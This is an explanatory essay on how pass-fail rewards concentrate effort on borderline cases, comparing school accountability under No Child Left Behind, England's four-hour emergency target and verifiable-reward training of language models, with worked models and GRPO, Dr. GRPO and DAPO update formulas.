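# How pass-fail thresholds in rewards steer effort toward borderline cases

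## Pass-fail rewards in schools, hospitals and language-model training

A pass-fail reward depends only on whether a result meets a cutoff, such as a test score, a time limit or a standard of correctness. This can draw effort toward cases that could go either way and away from cases that are sure to pass or sure to fail.

Davis (2007), in *The Real Story in Schools Struggling with NCLB* (Education Week), relayed a Washington Post report on a middle school in Rockville, Maryland. The principal had asked teachers to list their students and cross out those who would pass the state tests easily and those who had very little chance of passing. The economists Neal and Schanzenbach (2012) quote a line from the Post in their slides for *Left Behind by Design*: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." Students who might pass with some help got extra tutoring, while those who were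 far behind did not.

A made-up example shows why a principal might do this. Suppose the cutoff is 60 points and a term of tutoring adds five points to any student's score. A student who would have scored 58 now scores 63 and passes. Students who would have scored 30 or 90 also gain five points, but the school gets no additional passes from them.

Nobody knows a score in advance, so it is more exact to describe a case by its pass rate, p, which is the probability that it passes. A borderline case has a pass rate well away from both 0 and 1, so effort can change the outcome. With ordinary effort, far-below cases are almost certain to fail and far-above cases are almost certain to pass. Exceptional effort, such as a year of daily one-to-one teaching, might bring a far-below student up to the cutoff. American teachers call the borderline students "bubble kids", and researchers call the practice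 of concentrating on them educational triage.

### Schools: counting proficient students

The Rockville school was subject to the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, a US federal law that made annual testing a condition of federal funding for schools. States had to test reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8, and each state chose its own tests and its own score for "proficient". States then judged schools by a proficiency count, the number or share of students at or above that score. Section 1111 of the Act required each state to set "a single minimum percentage" of students who had to reach the proficient level. A school that met that minimum made "adequate yearly progress".

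The Act also had states define a "basic" level below proficient and an "advanced" level above it, but the required percentage depended only on how many students reached proficient. A school's figure did not change when a student rose from the bottom of the scale to basic, or from proficient to advanced. A school that missed its percentage could still pass under a rule known as safe harbor if the share of students short of proficient fell by a tenth from the year before, say from 40 percent to 36, and the school improved on another indicator such as graduation. This rule also counted how many students reached proficient, without measuring how far each had moved.

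Schools that kept missing the target had to let students transfer to other public schools and had to pay for extra services. They could eventually face reconstitution, a forced reorganization.

The Act required every student to be proficient within twelve years, by 2013–14. Its defenders could argue that this gave schools a reason to help even the weakest students. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in the working-paper version of their study, reply that many current students would leave their school long before the deadline. Their example is an eighth grader who reads at a fifth-grade level. One year of excellent teaching will probably not make that student proficient, and by ninth grade the student is usually in a different school. They also note that some states had by then obtained waivers to use more continuous measures of performance, so schools were not judged everywhere solely by the number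 of proficient students. Congress replaced the Act in 2015.

### Emergency departments: the four-hour target

In England, the government applied the same kind of rule to emergency waiting times, as *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes. From December 2004, public hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95 percent in November 2010. Managers whose hospitals repeatedly missed the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that fell short of 95 percent in a given week also paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, when the average payment for treating a patient was $140. Hospitals installed computer systems that tracked every wait and, in some departments, changed the color of the screen as a patient neared the limit.

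Unlike a test score, a patient's wait moves toward the cutoff by itself. Every patient starts on the passing side of the four-hour limit. Someone with a sprained wrist who will be home in an hour passes easily, and a patient whose blood results are due at three and a half hours is borderline. A patient who needs a bed in a full hospital may miss the limit by a wide margin. After four hours, the hospital's four-hour figure is the same whether that patient leaves ten minutes later or the next morning.

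The 95 percent target is still in force, but the National Health Service (NHS) last met it for a full year in 2013–14 and reached 74.9 percent in 2025–26, according to *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. NHS England, which runs the service, has set lower interim targets since 2023, most recently 85 percent by 2028–29. In 2025 it also set its first numerical target for waits of twelve hours or more, which should make up no more than a tenth of attendances. This adds a later cutoff for patients who have already missed the earlier one.

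### Language models: right-or-wrong answers

A language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Because the draws are random, the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Its pass rate on a question is the fraction of its answers that are correct over many attempts.

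Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples. In the first, the model must add up all the prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the second, the model must write a small computer program. The checker runs the program on inputs with known outputs and commonly returns 1 only if the program passes every test, so a program that fails one test gets the same reward as a program that fails all of them. Some developers prefer to give partial credit for the share of tests passed, which softens the cutoff.

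Training proceeds in rounds called training steps, each usually covering many tasks. For each task, the model makes G attempts, called rollouts, which together form a group. The checker marks every rollout, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to make text like the correct rollouts more probable. The program may return to the same tasks hundreds of times.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain the consequence with a group of eight attempts. If all eight are wrong, the program has no success to imitate, and if all eight are right, it has no failure to move away from. Either way, the group is silent, meaning it gives no learning signal to methods that compare attempts within a group, such as the widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Borderline tasks most often produce the mixed groups these methods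 can learn from.

So the arithmetic of the update in RLVR can shift effort toward borderline cases without anyone deciding to neglect the hard problems, whereas in Rockville the shift came from a principal's decision.

### A second cutoff for the institution

Schools and hospitals often face a cutoff for their overall rate as well as one for each case. Under No Child Left Behind, a student had to reach the proficient score, and the school had to reach a minimum percentage of proficient students. If that minimum was 60 percent, a school at 58 percent had a strong reason to get a few more students to pass, while a school at 90 percent had little. The minimum also applied separately to racial and ethnic groups, students from poor families, students with disabilities and students still learning English. A school well above the minimum overall could therefore be close to it for one group, and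 a student who belonged to several groups counted in each.

The hospital fines jumped at the second cutoff, the 95 percent target. A hospital with 1,000 emergency patients in a week, 50 of them late, meets the target exactly and pays nothing. With 51 late patients it misses the target and, under the rule as Gruber and colleagues describe it, owes $300 for each of the 51, or $15,300. A 52nd late patient adds only $300.

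By itself, such a rule would give a hospital far below 95 percent much less reason to hurry than one just short of it. But managers, doctors and regulators told Gruber and colleagues in interviews that hospitals cared about the four-hour limit and tried every day to get the highest share of patients they could within it. These are accounts of motives, from a period when national performance was close to the target. In 2025–26, every major emergency department was below the standard, with results ranging from 44 to 92 percent, according to the National Audit Office. It is hard to say how strongly the 95 percent line still affects their daily decisions.

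RLVR normally has no counterpart to this second cutoff. Each rollout receives a reward of 1 or 0 regardless of what share of the others succeed, although the size of the resulting update depends on the rest of the group.

### Three claims about who gains

Discussions of pass-fail rewards often conflate three claims: that gains are largest near the cutoff, that cases far from it gain nothing, and that those far cases are made worse off. Suppose a reward raises borderline students' year-end scores by five points, compared with what they would have scored without it. If it raises far-below students' scores by two points, gains are largest near the cutoff, but both groups benefit. If it leaves far-below students' scores unchanged, they gain nothing. If it lowers their scores by a point, it harms them, even if they still learn something during the year.

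Students described as "left behind" may have failed to benefit or been harmed. Neal and Schanzenbach distinguish the two when they write that many disadvantaged students "will not benefit and may be harmed". Krieg (2008) makes the stronger claim that academic growth was lower at both ends of the ability range.

Whether tutoring borderline students harms the students a school gives up on depends partly on where the hours come from. If the school would not otherwise have taught in those hours, the other students miss out on extra help but keep the teaching they had. If the hours come out of ordinary lessons, they lose some of that teaching. Each claim also depends on the comparison. A student far below the pass mark may do slightly better under a reward for the number of passes than under no incentive, but still worse than under a reward for every point gained.

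Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions, such as how a school would divide its hours if only the number of failures mattered, but they cannot show that real schools behave that way. Case studies can provide that evidence, and the Rockville story establishes that one principal saw the incentive and acted on it. The story contains no scores, though, so it does not show whether the crossed-off students learned any less. It also does not show how common the practice was.

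Test-score records can address all three claims, because researchers can compare students at each level of earlier achievement before and after a pass count came in. However, anything else that changed in the same year could also explain the differences they find. The problem is worse for the English hospitals, because the target applied everywhere and, as Gruber and colleagues note, there are no systematic waiting-time data from before 2004. Researchers instead look for bunching, which is an excess of cases just on the passing side of the cutoff, relative to the smooth distribution they would expect without the cutoff. Bunching is good evidence that staff responded to the cutoff, but working out which patients were better or worse off as a result takes further assumptions.

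Randomized trials assign pay schemes to teachers or schools by lot, which rules out most rival explanations. The most useful trials here compare a scheme that has a cutoff with one that doesn't. Researchers who train language models have even more control, because they can train two copies of the same model and change only the reward or the mix of tasks. They can then identify the cause of a difference for that model and those tasks, but they learn little about how a teacher would respond.

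### Cases as ends and cases as training material

Even where the pattern of gains looks the same, it means something different in schools and hospitals than in language-model training, because students and patients matter for their own sake. If a student far below the pass mark learns nothing for a year, another student's pass does not make up for it.

A training task, such as adding up the primes below 20, matters mainly for what the model learns from it, since the checker already has the answer. Lambert reports that improvement on training questions carries over to new questions and to some new subject areas. A developer may therefore drop tasks on purpose. DAPO, one method that Bay and Yearick analyze, discards groups of answers that all received the same reward, because they contribute nothing to the update. Dropping them to save computation wrongs no one, but a teacher who passes over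 students for the same reason is deciding which children get help.

Neglect can still do harm in training, because the tasks a model always fails may require the very skills its developers want it to acquire. But a problem the model almost never solves early in training may become borderline once the model has learned from easier ones, while the eighth grader who reads at a fifth-grade level will have moved on to another school. For language models, the relevant measure is therefore the trained model's performance on new problems of each difficulty. Far cases are worse off if the model solves problems of that kind less often than it otherwise would have.

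## Why a cutoff draws effort to borderline cases: the economic model

The Rockville principal's advice to skip both the hopeless and the safe students follows from a short calculation in Neal and Schanzenbach's mathematical model. They treat a school as a single decision maker that chooses how much teaching to give each student beyond a minimum that the district can observe and enforce.

### The benefit of one more point

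In the model, a student's test score has three parts:

score = a + e + ε

The first part, a, is ability, the score the student would get on average with ordinary teaching. It includes everything that earlier schools and the family have already contributed, so it isn't the same as inborn talent. The second part, e, is extra teaching, measured in the points it adds. The last part, ε, is noise, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. It can raise or lower the score, and small effects are more likely than large ones.

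A student passes if their score reaches the cutoff, T. Each point of extra teaching costs the school a fixed amount, c, and the accountability system imposes a penalty that grows with the number of students who fail. Neal and Schanzenbach assume that each further failure adds more to the penalty than the one before. They also assume that the school has many students, so the noise averages out and the actual number of failures is close to the expected number. The school chooses the extra teaching that minimizes the sum of the teaching cost and the penalty.

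Suppose the school gives one student one more point. This changes the result only if the student would otherwise have missed the cutoff by less than a point. The probability of such a near miss is roughly f(T − a − e), where f is the density of the noise, meaning how likely noise of a given size is. The quantity in parentheses is the gap between the cutoff and the student's expected score. If one more pass saves the school an amount V, then

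benefit of one more point = V × f(T − a − e)

V is the slope of the penalty, or how much the penalty falls when one fewer student fails. At the school's best allocation, this benefit equals c for every student who gets extra teaching and is at most c for those who get none.

Since small amounts of noise are the most likely, f is highest when the gap is zero and falls on both sides. An extra point therefore raises the chance of passing most for a student whose expected score is exactly at the cutoff. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a common bell-shaped curve, its density at the gap is p(1 − p)/s, where p is the student's pass rate and s sets how spread out the noise is. The product p(1 − p) peaks at one quarter when p is one half, and it is close to zero when a student is almost sure to pass or fail. The same product appears in the mathematics of training language models on right-or-wrong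 rewards.

### A worked example

Suppose the cutoff is 60 and the noise is logistic with a scale of 5, which is a standard deviation of about 9 points. Each pass is worth 100 to the school, and raising a student's expected score by one point costs 2. The benefit of one more point is then 100 × p(1 − p)/5, or 20p(1 − p), where p is the student's chance of passing. This benefit is 5 for a student at the cutoff and falls to 2 for a student with an expected score of 70.3, who passes 89 percent of the time. Beyond that score, another point costs more than it is worth, so the school raises every student it helps to 70.3 and stops.

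The table shows what this means for six students. The net gains are rounded after subtracting.

| Expected score without help | Pass rate without help | Benefit of the first point | Points needed to reach 70.3 | Value of the higher pass rate | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 45.3 | 88.6 | 90.6 | −2.0 |
| 30 | 0.2% | 0.05 | 40.3 | 88.5 | 80.6 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 1.8% | 0.35 | 30.3 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 26.3 |
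| 50 | 11.9% | 2.1 | 20.3 | 76.8 | 40.6 | 36.2 |
| 58 | 40.1% | 4.8 | 12.3 | 48.6 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| 65 | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 5.0 |

A student at 90 gets no extra teaching, because even the first point would bring in far less than 2. Economists call this a corner solution because the school would choose a negative amount of extra teaching if it could, but the minimum is zero.

At the lower end, by contrast, extra teaching starts at a loss. For the student at 30, the first point is worth only 0.05, and each point is worth less than the effort it takes until the student reaches 49.7. The next twenty or so points are worth more than the effort they take, and together they more than make up for the loss. Helping this student is therefore worthwhile only if the school continues through nearly all of those points. For the student at 25, the loss-making stretch is too long for the later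 gains to make up for it. The break-even point is an expected score of about 26, and the school gives no extra teaching to anyone below it.

Of all the students the school helps, the weakest get the most help, since they have the furthest to go to reach 70.3. The student at 30 gets 40 points of extra teaching and the student at 58 gets 12. A student just above 26 gets about 44 points, while a student just below gets none. Neal and Schanzenbach note that this jump could disappear if teachers were unsure how able each student was. They put little weight on exactly how help varies with ability, and emphasize instead that some students at the ends of the ability range may get nothing.

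They also prove that the neglected students must be at the bottom or top of the score range. Suppose the school helped the students at 30 and 65 but skipped the one at 50. Raising the first student from 30 to 70.3 takes 40.3 points. The same points could instead raise that student to 50 and the student at 50 to 70.3. The cost and the expected number of passes would be the same, since one student would still end at 50 and another at 70.3. But one more point for a student at 50 is worth 2.1 and costs 2, so the school can improve on this arrangement, which means the original plan wasn't the best one either.

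### Scarce teaching time

So far the school could buy unlimited teaching at 2 per point, but real schools have limited teachers and hours. The five students worth helping in the table would need about 109 points in total. If the school has only 20 points to give, it does best by giving 14 to the student at 50 and 6 to the student at 58, which brings both to 64. This adds 0.86 to the expected number of passes, while giving all 20 to the student at 30 would add 0.12.

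Schools often have to give help in fixed blocks, such as the term of tutoring that adds five points in the earlier example. A block is worth the most to the school, 24.5, when it goes to a student at 57.5. It is worth 15 for a student at 50 or 65, 0.4 for a student at 30, and 0.2 for a student at 90. With smaller blocks, the best starting score is closer to 60.

When time is scarce, helping a student must bring a higher return to be worthwhile. If the school can get a return of 4 from each point by using it elsewhere, it should help only students for whom the return is at least 4 per point. The range of students worth helping shrinks from 26–70 to 49–65. The student at 30 is one of the first to lose help, though that student would have received the most help of anyone in the table if time had been plentiful.

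Score gains plotted against earlier achievement should therefore form a hump, with the position of its peak depending on how much time is available. The peak should be just below the cutoff when there is very little time to spare, but could be at a much lower level of earlier achievement when there is plenty. Gains near zero at both ends of the achievement range are consistent with either case.

Nobody in the model is worse off because of the cutoff. Neal and Schanzenbach point out that this follows from their assumptions that the district enforces the minimum perfectly and that there are no whole-class lessons whose level or pace the school could change. They write that pitching every lesson at students near the cutoff could directly harm other students. The model can therefore explain why students far below the cutoff gain nothing, but any loss to them would have to come from something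 the model leaves out.

### Higher cutoffs, noisier tests and costlier teaching

The next table shows how the range of students worth helping changes when one number in the example changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Expected scores worth helping | Level to which the school raises them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 to 70 | 70 |
| Cutoff of 65 instead of 60 | 31 to 75 | 75 |
| Noise scale of 10 instead of 5 | 39 to 70 | 70 |
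| Pass worth 60 instead of 100 | 44 to 67 | 67 |

A higher cutoff moves the whole range up. A student at 72, who used to be safe, now gets 3 points of extra teaching, and the student at 30 gets none. Neal and Schanzenbach find it ironic that high standards, which supporters of No Child Left Behind presented as a cure for low expectations, could leave more of the weakest students without help. They add that this need not happen. More students fail at first under a higher cutoff, and since each further failure hurts the school more than the last, preventing one is worth more. In the example, the student at 30 would be worth helping again if the value of a pass rose from 100 to 103. Among strong students, however, a higher cutoff can only bring more into the range.

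A noisier test makes the result depend more on luck and less on teaching. When the noise scale doubles, a point of teaching is worth at most 2.5, and 40 points of teaching for the student at 30 are no longer worth the cost. But noise also gives weak students a better chance of passing by luck, and a little teaching can raise that chance. A five-point block is now worth 2.8 instead of 0.4 for the student at 30, and 12.4 instead of 24.5 for a student at 57.5. A school therefore has less reason to put weak students through a long program or to concentrate small blocks of teaching near the cutoff. If the noise scale goes above 12.5, no student gains enough from a point of teaching to justify its cost of 2.

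The example also assumes that raising a score by a point takes the same effort for every student. Neal and Schanzenbach say that economists more often assume that teaching does more for students who already know more, so raising a weak student's score by a point takes more work. A modest difference in effort is enough to change the outcome. The student at 30 drops out if each point takes 2.2 units of effort, and the student at 40 drops out if each point takes 3.

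### When the school has its own target

The value of one more pass also depends on how close the school is to its required percentage. Suppose a school of 100 students needs 60 passes and faces a sanction worth 1,000 if it falls short. Luck makes the number of passes vary around its expected value with a standard deviation of 4. Raising the expected number of passes by one is then worth 1,000 times the probability density of the number of passes at 60.

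If the school expects exactly 60 passes, one more pass is worth about 100, as in the first example. If it expects 56 or 64, one more is worth about 60, and the range of students worth helping narrows to 44–67. If it expects 52 or 68, one more is worth only 13.5, and the school has no reason to give anyone extra teaching for the sake of the target. An extra point of teaching costs 2 and raises a student's chance of passing by at most 5 percentage points, so a pass must be worth at least 40 to justify it.

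But for a school well short of the target, counting one pass at a time can be misleading, for the same reason as with the student at 30. A school that expects 50 passes has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching 60. If it could buy 14 more expected passes at 50 each, it would spend 700 and raise that chance to 84 percent. The increase would be worth about 835. The school might therefore make one large effort or none at all. The safe harbor rule gave schools like this one a nearer target.

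Neal and Schanzenbach assume a different penalty, under which an extra pass is worth more to a school the more of its students fail. With a single step of this kind, the pressure is instead strongest in schools near the target and may vanish in schools far above it. In both cases, schools with many strong students face little pressure. Writing on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, Neal and Schanzenbach observed that schools in well-off communities often had little to fear from the law, while those with many disadvantaged students faced a constant threat of failure even when they taught well. They expected this threat to make teachers less willing to work in disadvantaged schools, which would hurt students there however the schools divided their teaching hours.

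When a school has separate targets for different groups of students, a pass is worth more if it comes from a student whose group is close to its target. The model therefore predicts that two students with the same expected score can get different amounts of help. *Which Students are Left Behind?*, a study of third- and fourth-grade mathematics scores, reports a pattern consistent with this prediction. In schools likely to be sanctioned, students from racial groups that were already succeeding gained less than comparable students in schools that met the standard.

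### Several cutoffs, average scores and gains

Adding more cutoffs can weaken the pull of any one of them. By spring 2007, according to Neal and Schanzenbach, seventeen states gave schools partial credit for students who reached a lower score. Suppose reaching 40 counts as half a pass and reaching 60 counts as a full pass, still worth 100. The range of students worth helping then runs from 23 to 65, so the school now helps the student at 25 and stops helping students between 65 and 70. The difference is greater for a school that can give only small blocks of help. A five-point block for the student at 30 is now worth 7.7, up from 0.4, and a block at 57.5 is worth 13.2, down from 24.5.

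Students too far below the lowest cutoff or too far above the highest still attract no extra effort, so the scheme works only if the cutoffs cover the range of students' scores. In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper describe a Tanzanian scheme designed with this in mind. It paid teachers for each skill a student mastered, from recognizing numbers up to multiplication, and teachers earned more per pass for skills that fewer students passed.

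A school can also be judged by its students' average score, with no cutoff. Every point then counts the same, whoever gains it. This removes the reason to favor students near a cutoff, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone gets help. If raising a score by one point takes the same effort for every student, the school has no reason to favor one over another. It stops once further points no longer reduce the penalty enough to justify the effort, and by then it may have skipped some students entirely, though the model doesn't determine which ones.

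The guarantee requires that each further point for the same student cost more than the last. Suppose that e points of extra teaching for one student cost e²/10, so the first point costs 0.1 and the tenth about 2. If every point gained is worth 2 to the school, it does best by giving each student 10 points. If instead the school gets 100 for each student who reaches a cutoff of 60, the student at 58 would get about 11 points, the student at 50 about 17 and the student at 40 about 23. The students at 30 and 90 would each get about a quarter of a point. So rising costs don't remove the neglect that a cutoff causes, and among the students who get substantial help, the weakest still get the most.

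Average scores have two other weaknesses. A student who is already near the top of the test's scale, or who would score zero either way, can learn a lot without their score changing, so a school has less reason to teach them. A school whose students arrive knowing less also has to work harder to reach the same average.

Value-added measures deal with the second problem by judging a school on how much its students' scores rise between two tests. Subtracting the earlier scores doesn't change which students a school gains most by teaching, since a point counts the same whichever student gains it. But a school with a weak intake can now reach the same result for the same effort as a school with a strong one, so Neal and Schanzenbach consider value added the more attractive of the two. Five states were using it by spring 2007.

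Their main doubt is about the test scale. Value added treats students evenly only if a one-point gain takes the same effort anywhere on the test, and as they put it on VoxEU, "knowledge does not come on a natural scale." If a gain takes twice as much effort for students at the bottom, so that e points take e²/5 units of effort, those students get 5 points of teaching in the example while everyone else gets 10. An education authority could set separate targets for students who start at different levels and adjust them with experience. However, measures of growth are much noisier than measures of current achievement, and splitting students into small groups makes them noisier still.

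### Contests that every student can win

Becker and Rosen (1992), in *The learning effect of assessment and evaluation in high school*, concluded that tests with consequences for students won't motivate all of them unless they "compete in contests they have a chance to win." A single standard fails that condition when students differ widely in ability, because some will pass and others will fail however hard they work. Sports use handicaps to solve a similar problem, and Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that handicaps can also work when workers are paid by rank. In their model, paying by rank can produce the same effort as paying for each unit of output. If the employer knows workers' abilities in advance, a suitable handicap lets strong and weak workers compete efficiently in the same firm.

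Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, apply this idea to teachers. At the start of the year, the authority places each student in a comparison set with students elsewhere who have the same earlier achievement and similar classmates. Everyone takes a test at the end, and each student's percentile is the share of the comparison set that the student matched or beat. The teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of the students' percentiles. In effect, the teacher competes in many two-way contests, one for each comparison between students, and earns a fixed amount for each win.

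This scheme still bases pay on a pass-fail result, but to pass, a student must now outscore another teacher's student who started at the same level. If both teachers work equally hard, the chance of winning is one half, whether the student starts at 30 or 90. Every case is therefore borderline, and an extra point of teaching counts equally for every student.

The size of the prize follows from the density condition. Let h(0) be the increase in the chance of winning from one extra point of teaching when the two sides are level, and let R be what a point of learning is worth to society. A prize of R/h(0) makes an extra point worth exactly R to the teacher. With logistic noise of scale 5 on both sides, h(0) is 1/30, so if a point of learning is worth 2, the prize should be 60. With teaching costs of e²/10, a teacher whose rivals give each student 10 points does best to give each student 10 points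 as well. This matches the average-score scheme, but the authority only needs to know who did better than whom, even if the points on the test aren't all equal. It can therefore write a completely new test every year, which makes it harder for teachers to drill students on old questions.

The scheme works only if there is enough noise. If the noise scale were 1 instead of 5, a small lead would almost guarantee a win, and the formula would give a prize of only 12. A teacher who gave each student 10 points of teaching would then spend 10 per student and win only 6 on average, so giving none would be better. Barlevy and Neal prove that when the noise is large enough, the efficient outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no teacher gains by departing from it alone.

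They also assume that teachers are equally able, that the authority can match teachers of equal ability, or at least that no teacher knows more than the others about who is better. If teachers privately know how good they are, they all put in less than the efficient effort, though a larger prize may bring them closer to it. If luck matters more for some students than for others, the prize has to vary by student. If classmates affect each other's learning, the authority has to match whole classes. Few classes match exactly, so in practice it would have to estimate each student's percentile statistically, which works best with very many students.

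Even when all these conditions hold, the scheme doesn't guarantee equal attention. It leads teachers to do what an education authority would choose if it valued a unit of learning equally for every student and weighed the total against the effort of teaching. A weak student who learns less from an hour of tutoring can therefore get fewer hours. In the simplest version of the model, everyone gets some individual tutoring, but only because Barlevy and Neal assume that the first bit of effort for any student is almost no burden to the teacher.

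Mbiti and colleagues point out that if teaching is equally productive at every level, cutoffs lead teachers to neglect the lowest- and highest-scoring students, while pay for percentile doesn't. The difference shrinks if students who know more also learn more from the same teaching, because teachers paid by percentile then have reason to favor those students. In their trial in Tanzania, a scheme with several cutoffs raised scores at least as much as pay for percentile did.

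## How right-or-wrong rewards weight tasks in language-model training

In RLVR, the update formula gives each task a weight that depends largely on how often the model solves it.

### The slope of the pass rate

The simplest version of the mechanism gives each task a single parameter, θ, that affects no other task. The task's pass rate is then

p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ))

The model solves the task half the time when θ is 0, about 5 percent of the time when θ is −3, and about 95 percent of the time when θ is 3. Training raises θ, and the slope of the pass rate shows how much a small increase achieves:

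slope = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.0475 at 0.05, and about 0.001 at 0.001. If θ rises by 0.1, the pass rate rises by about 2.5 percentage points on the borderline task, about half a point on the task at 0.05, and a hundredth of a point on the task at 0.001.

Bay and Yearick use this one-parameter task to illustrate their results. They don't connect it with schools, but one substitution turns it into Neal and Schanzenbach's model. If the noise is logistic with scale s, a student with ability a and extra teaching e passes a test with cutoff T with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + e − T)/s)). The substitution is θ = (a + e − T)/s, which is how far the expected score lies above the cutoff in units of s. One more point of teaching raises θ by 1/s, so it raises the pass rate by p(1 − p)/s, the same density that determined the value of a point of teaching.

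However, the school could also look ahead. It gave 40 points of teaching to the student at 30 because the later points more than made up for the early ones. A training program follows only the current slope. Suppose each step raises θ by exactly the slope. A task that starts at a pass rate of 0.05 then reaches one half after about 25 steps, while one that starts at 0.001 takes about 1,000 because it improves very slowly at first.

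In a real model, the same parameters affect many tasks at once, and the slope has a second factor. Every answer has a gradient, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more probable as fast as possible. The slope of the pass rate is

p(1 − p) × (average gradient of right answers − average gradient of wrong answers)

This follows because the slope equals p times the average gradient of the right answers, and the gradients of all answers average to zero, since their probabilities must add up to 1. The average for wrong answers is therefore −p/(1 − p) times the average for right ones, and substituting this into the formula gives p times the average for right answers, which is the slope.

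The contrast between right and wrong answers is always 1 in the one-parameter task, but it can vary from task to task in a real model. A hard task with an unusually strong contrast could therefore have a steeper slope than a borderline task.

### How GRPO turns marks into an update

The training program doesn't know p, so it works from the rollouts. Earlier methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train a second model to predict how well an attempt will turn out, which takes a lot of computation. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the rest of its group. It assigns every rollout an advantage, a number that is positive if the update should make that text more probable and negative if it should make it less probable:

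advantage = (reward − average reward in the group)/σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If k of the G rollouts are right, the average reward is k/G and

σ = √(k(G − k))/G

This measures how much the marks vary. It is zero when they are all the same and peaks at one half when they are split evenly between right and wrong.

Suppose two of eight rollouts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so each right rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. If q is the share of rollouts that are right, each right one gets √((1 − q)/q) and each wrong one gets −√(q/(1 − q)), so the rarer kind of answer gets the larger advantage in absolute value.

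To get the update for the task, the program multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage and averages over the group. The k right rollouts each have an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ), so together they contribute their average gradient times k(G − k)/(G²σ). The G − k wrong rollouts each have an advantage of −k/(Gσ), so they contribute their average gradient times the same number with a minus sign. Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², this number is σ²/σ, which is just σ. Therefore

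update = σ × (average gradient of right rollouts − average gradient of wrong rollouts)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. They describe σ as the length of the update, which is true only if the contrast between right and wrong rollouts has length 1, as it does in the one-parameter task. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already given the formula for groups of finite size in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, and they credit it to earlier work. Bay and Yearick's main addition is to work out what the formula implies for the choice of group size and for silent groups.

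The identity is exact only for the first update on a batch of rollouts. Many programs make several updates from the same batch and limit how far each can change the probability of any piece of text. Some also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Bay and Yearick leave these features out.

### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed dropping the division by σ, so that the contrast is multiplied by σ² instead of σ. The resulting method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), also drops the division by the length of each answer, which had weakened the penalty on each word of a long wrong answer.

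Dr. GRPO is the same, up to a constant factor, as an older leave-one-out method that compares each rollout with the average of the others. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the algebra. In a group of eight, every Dr. GRPO advantage is seven-eighths of the leave-one-out advantage, and a slightly larger step size makes up the difference. Averaged over many groups, the Dr. GRPO update follows the gradient of the pass rate itself.

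*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps GRPO's division by σ but discards groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong, and draws more tasks until the batch is full. The team did this because the model got more and more tasks right on every attempt as training went on, so fewer tasks in each batch contributed to the update. This was the last of several changes the team made to GRPO, and adding it raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 42 to 50 percent.

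The table gives the number by which each method multiplies the contrast for a group of eight.

| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | Group discarded and replaced |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

GRPO biases training toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty tasks with or without DAPO's filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes this bias to the filter, because a hard task nearly always produces a silent group when the group size is fixed. But a silent group adds nothing to the update whether the program keeps it or not. If the program draws replacements at random from the same collection of tasks, refilling the batch increases every task's expected contribution in the same proportion. Hard tasks get a larger share only if the program makes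 more attempts at them, as *Reinforce-Ada* proposes.

### Why GRPO has a "difficulty bias"

Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by σ gives questions that are too easy or too hard a higher weight in the update. They call this a difficulty bias, and they dropped the division because of it. Their argument seems to contradict the table, where GRPO's multiplier is largest for an even split.

Ignoring signs, the advantages in a group add up to the most when half the answers are right. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as 2G√(p(1 − p)), where G is the number of rollouts in the group and p is the share of right answers. For a group of eight, the total is 8 when the answers split evenly and 5.3 when only one is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that the advantage formula "shouts loudest" about tasks that are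 almost decided, such as a group that splits seven to one. That is true only of the one rollout that differs from the rest. A single right answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a right answer in an evenly split group, but the seven wrong answers have advantages of only −0.38 each.

The bias appears only when we compare GRPO with a method that maximizes the plain average pass rate, as Dr. GRPO does. For very large groups, GRPO's multiplier is √(p(1 − p)), which equals the slope, p(1 − p), times an extra weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight corresponds to V in the school model, the value of one more pass. It is as if the school earned more for a pass by a student who was very likely to fail, or very likely to pass anyway.

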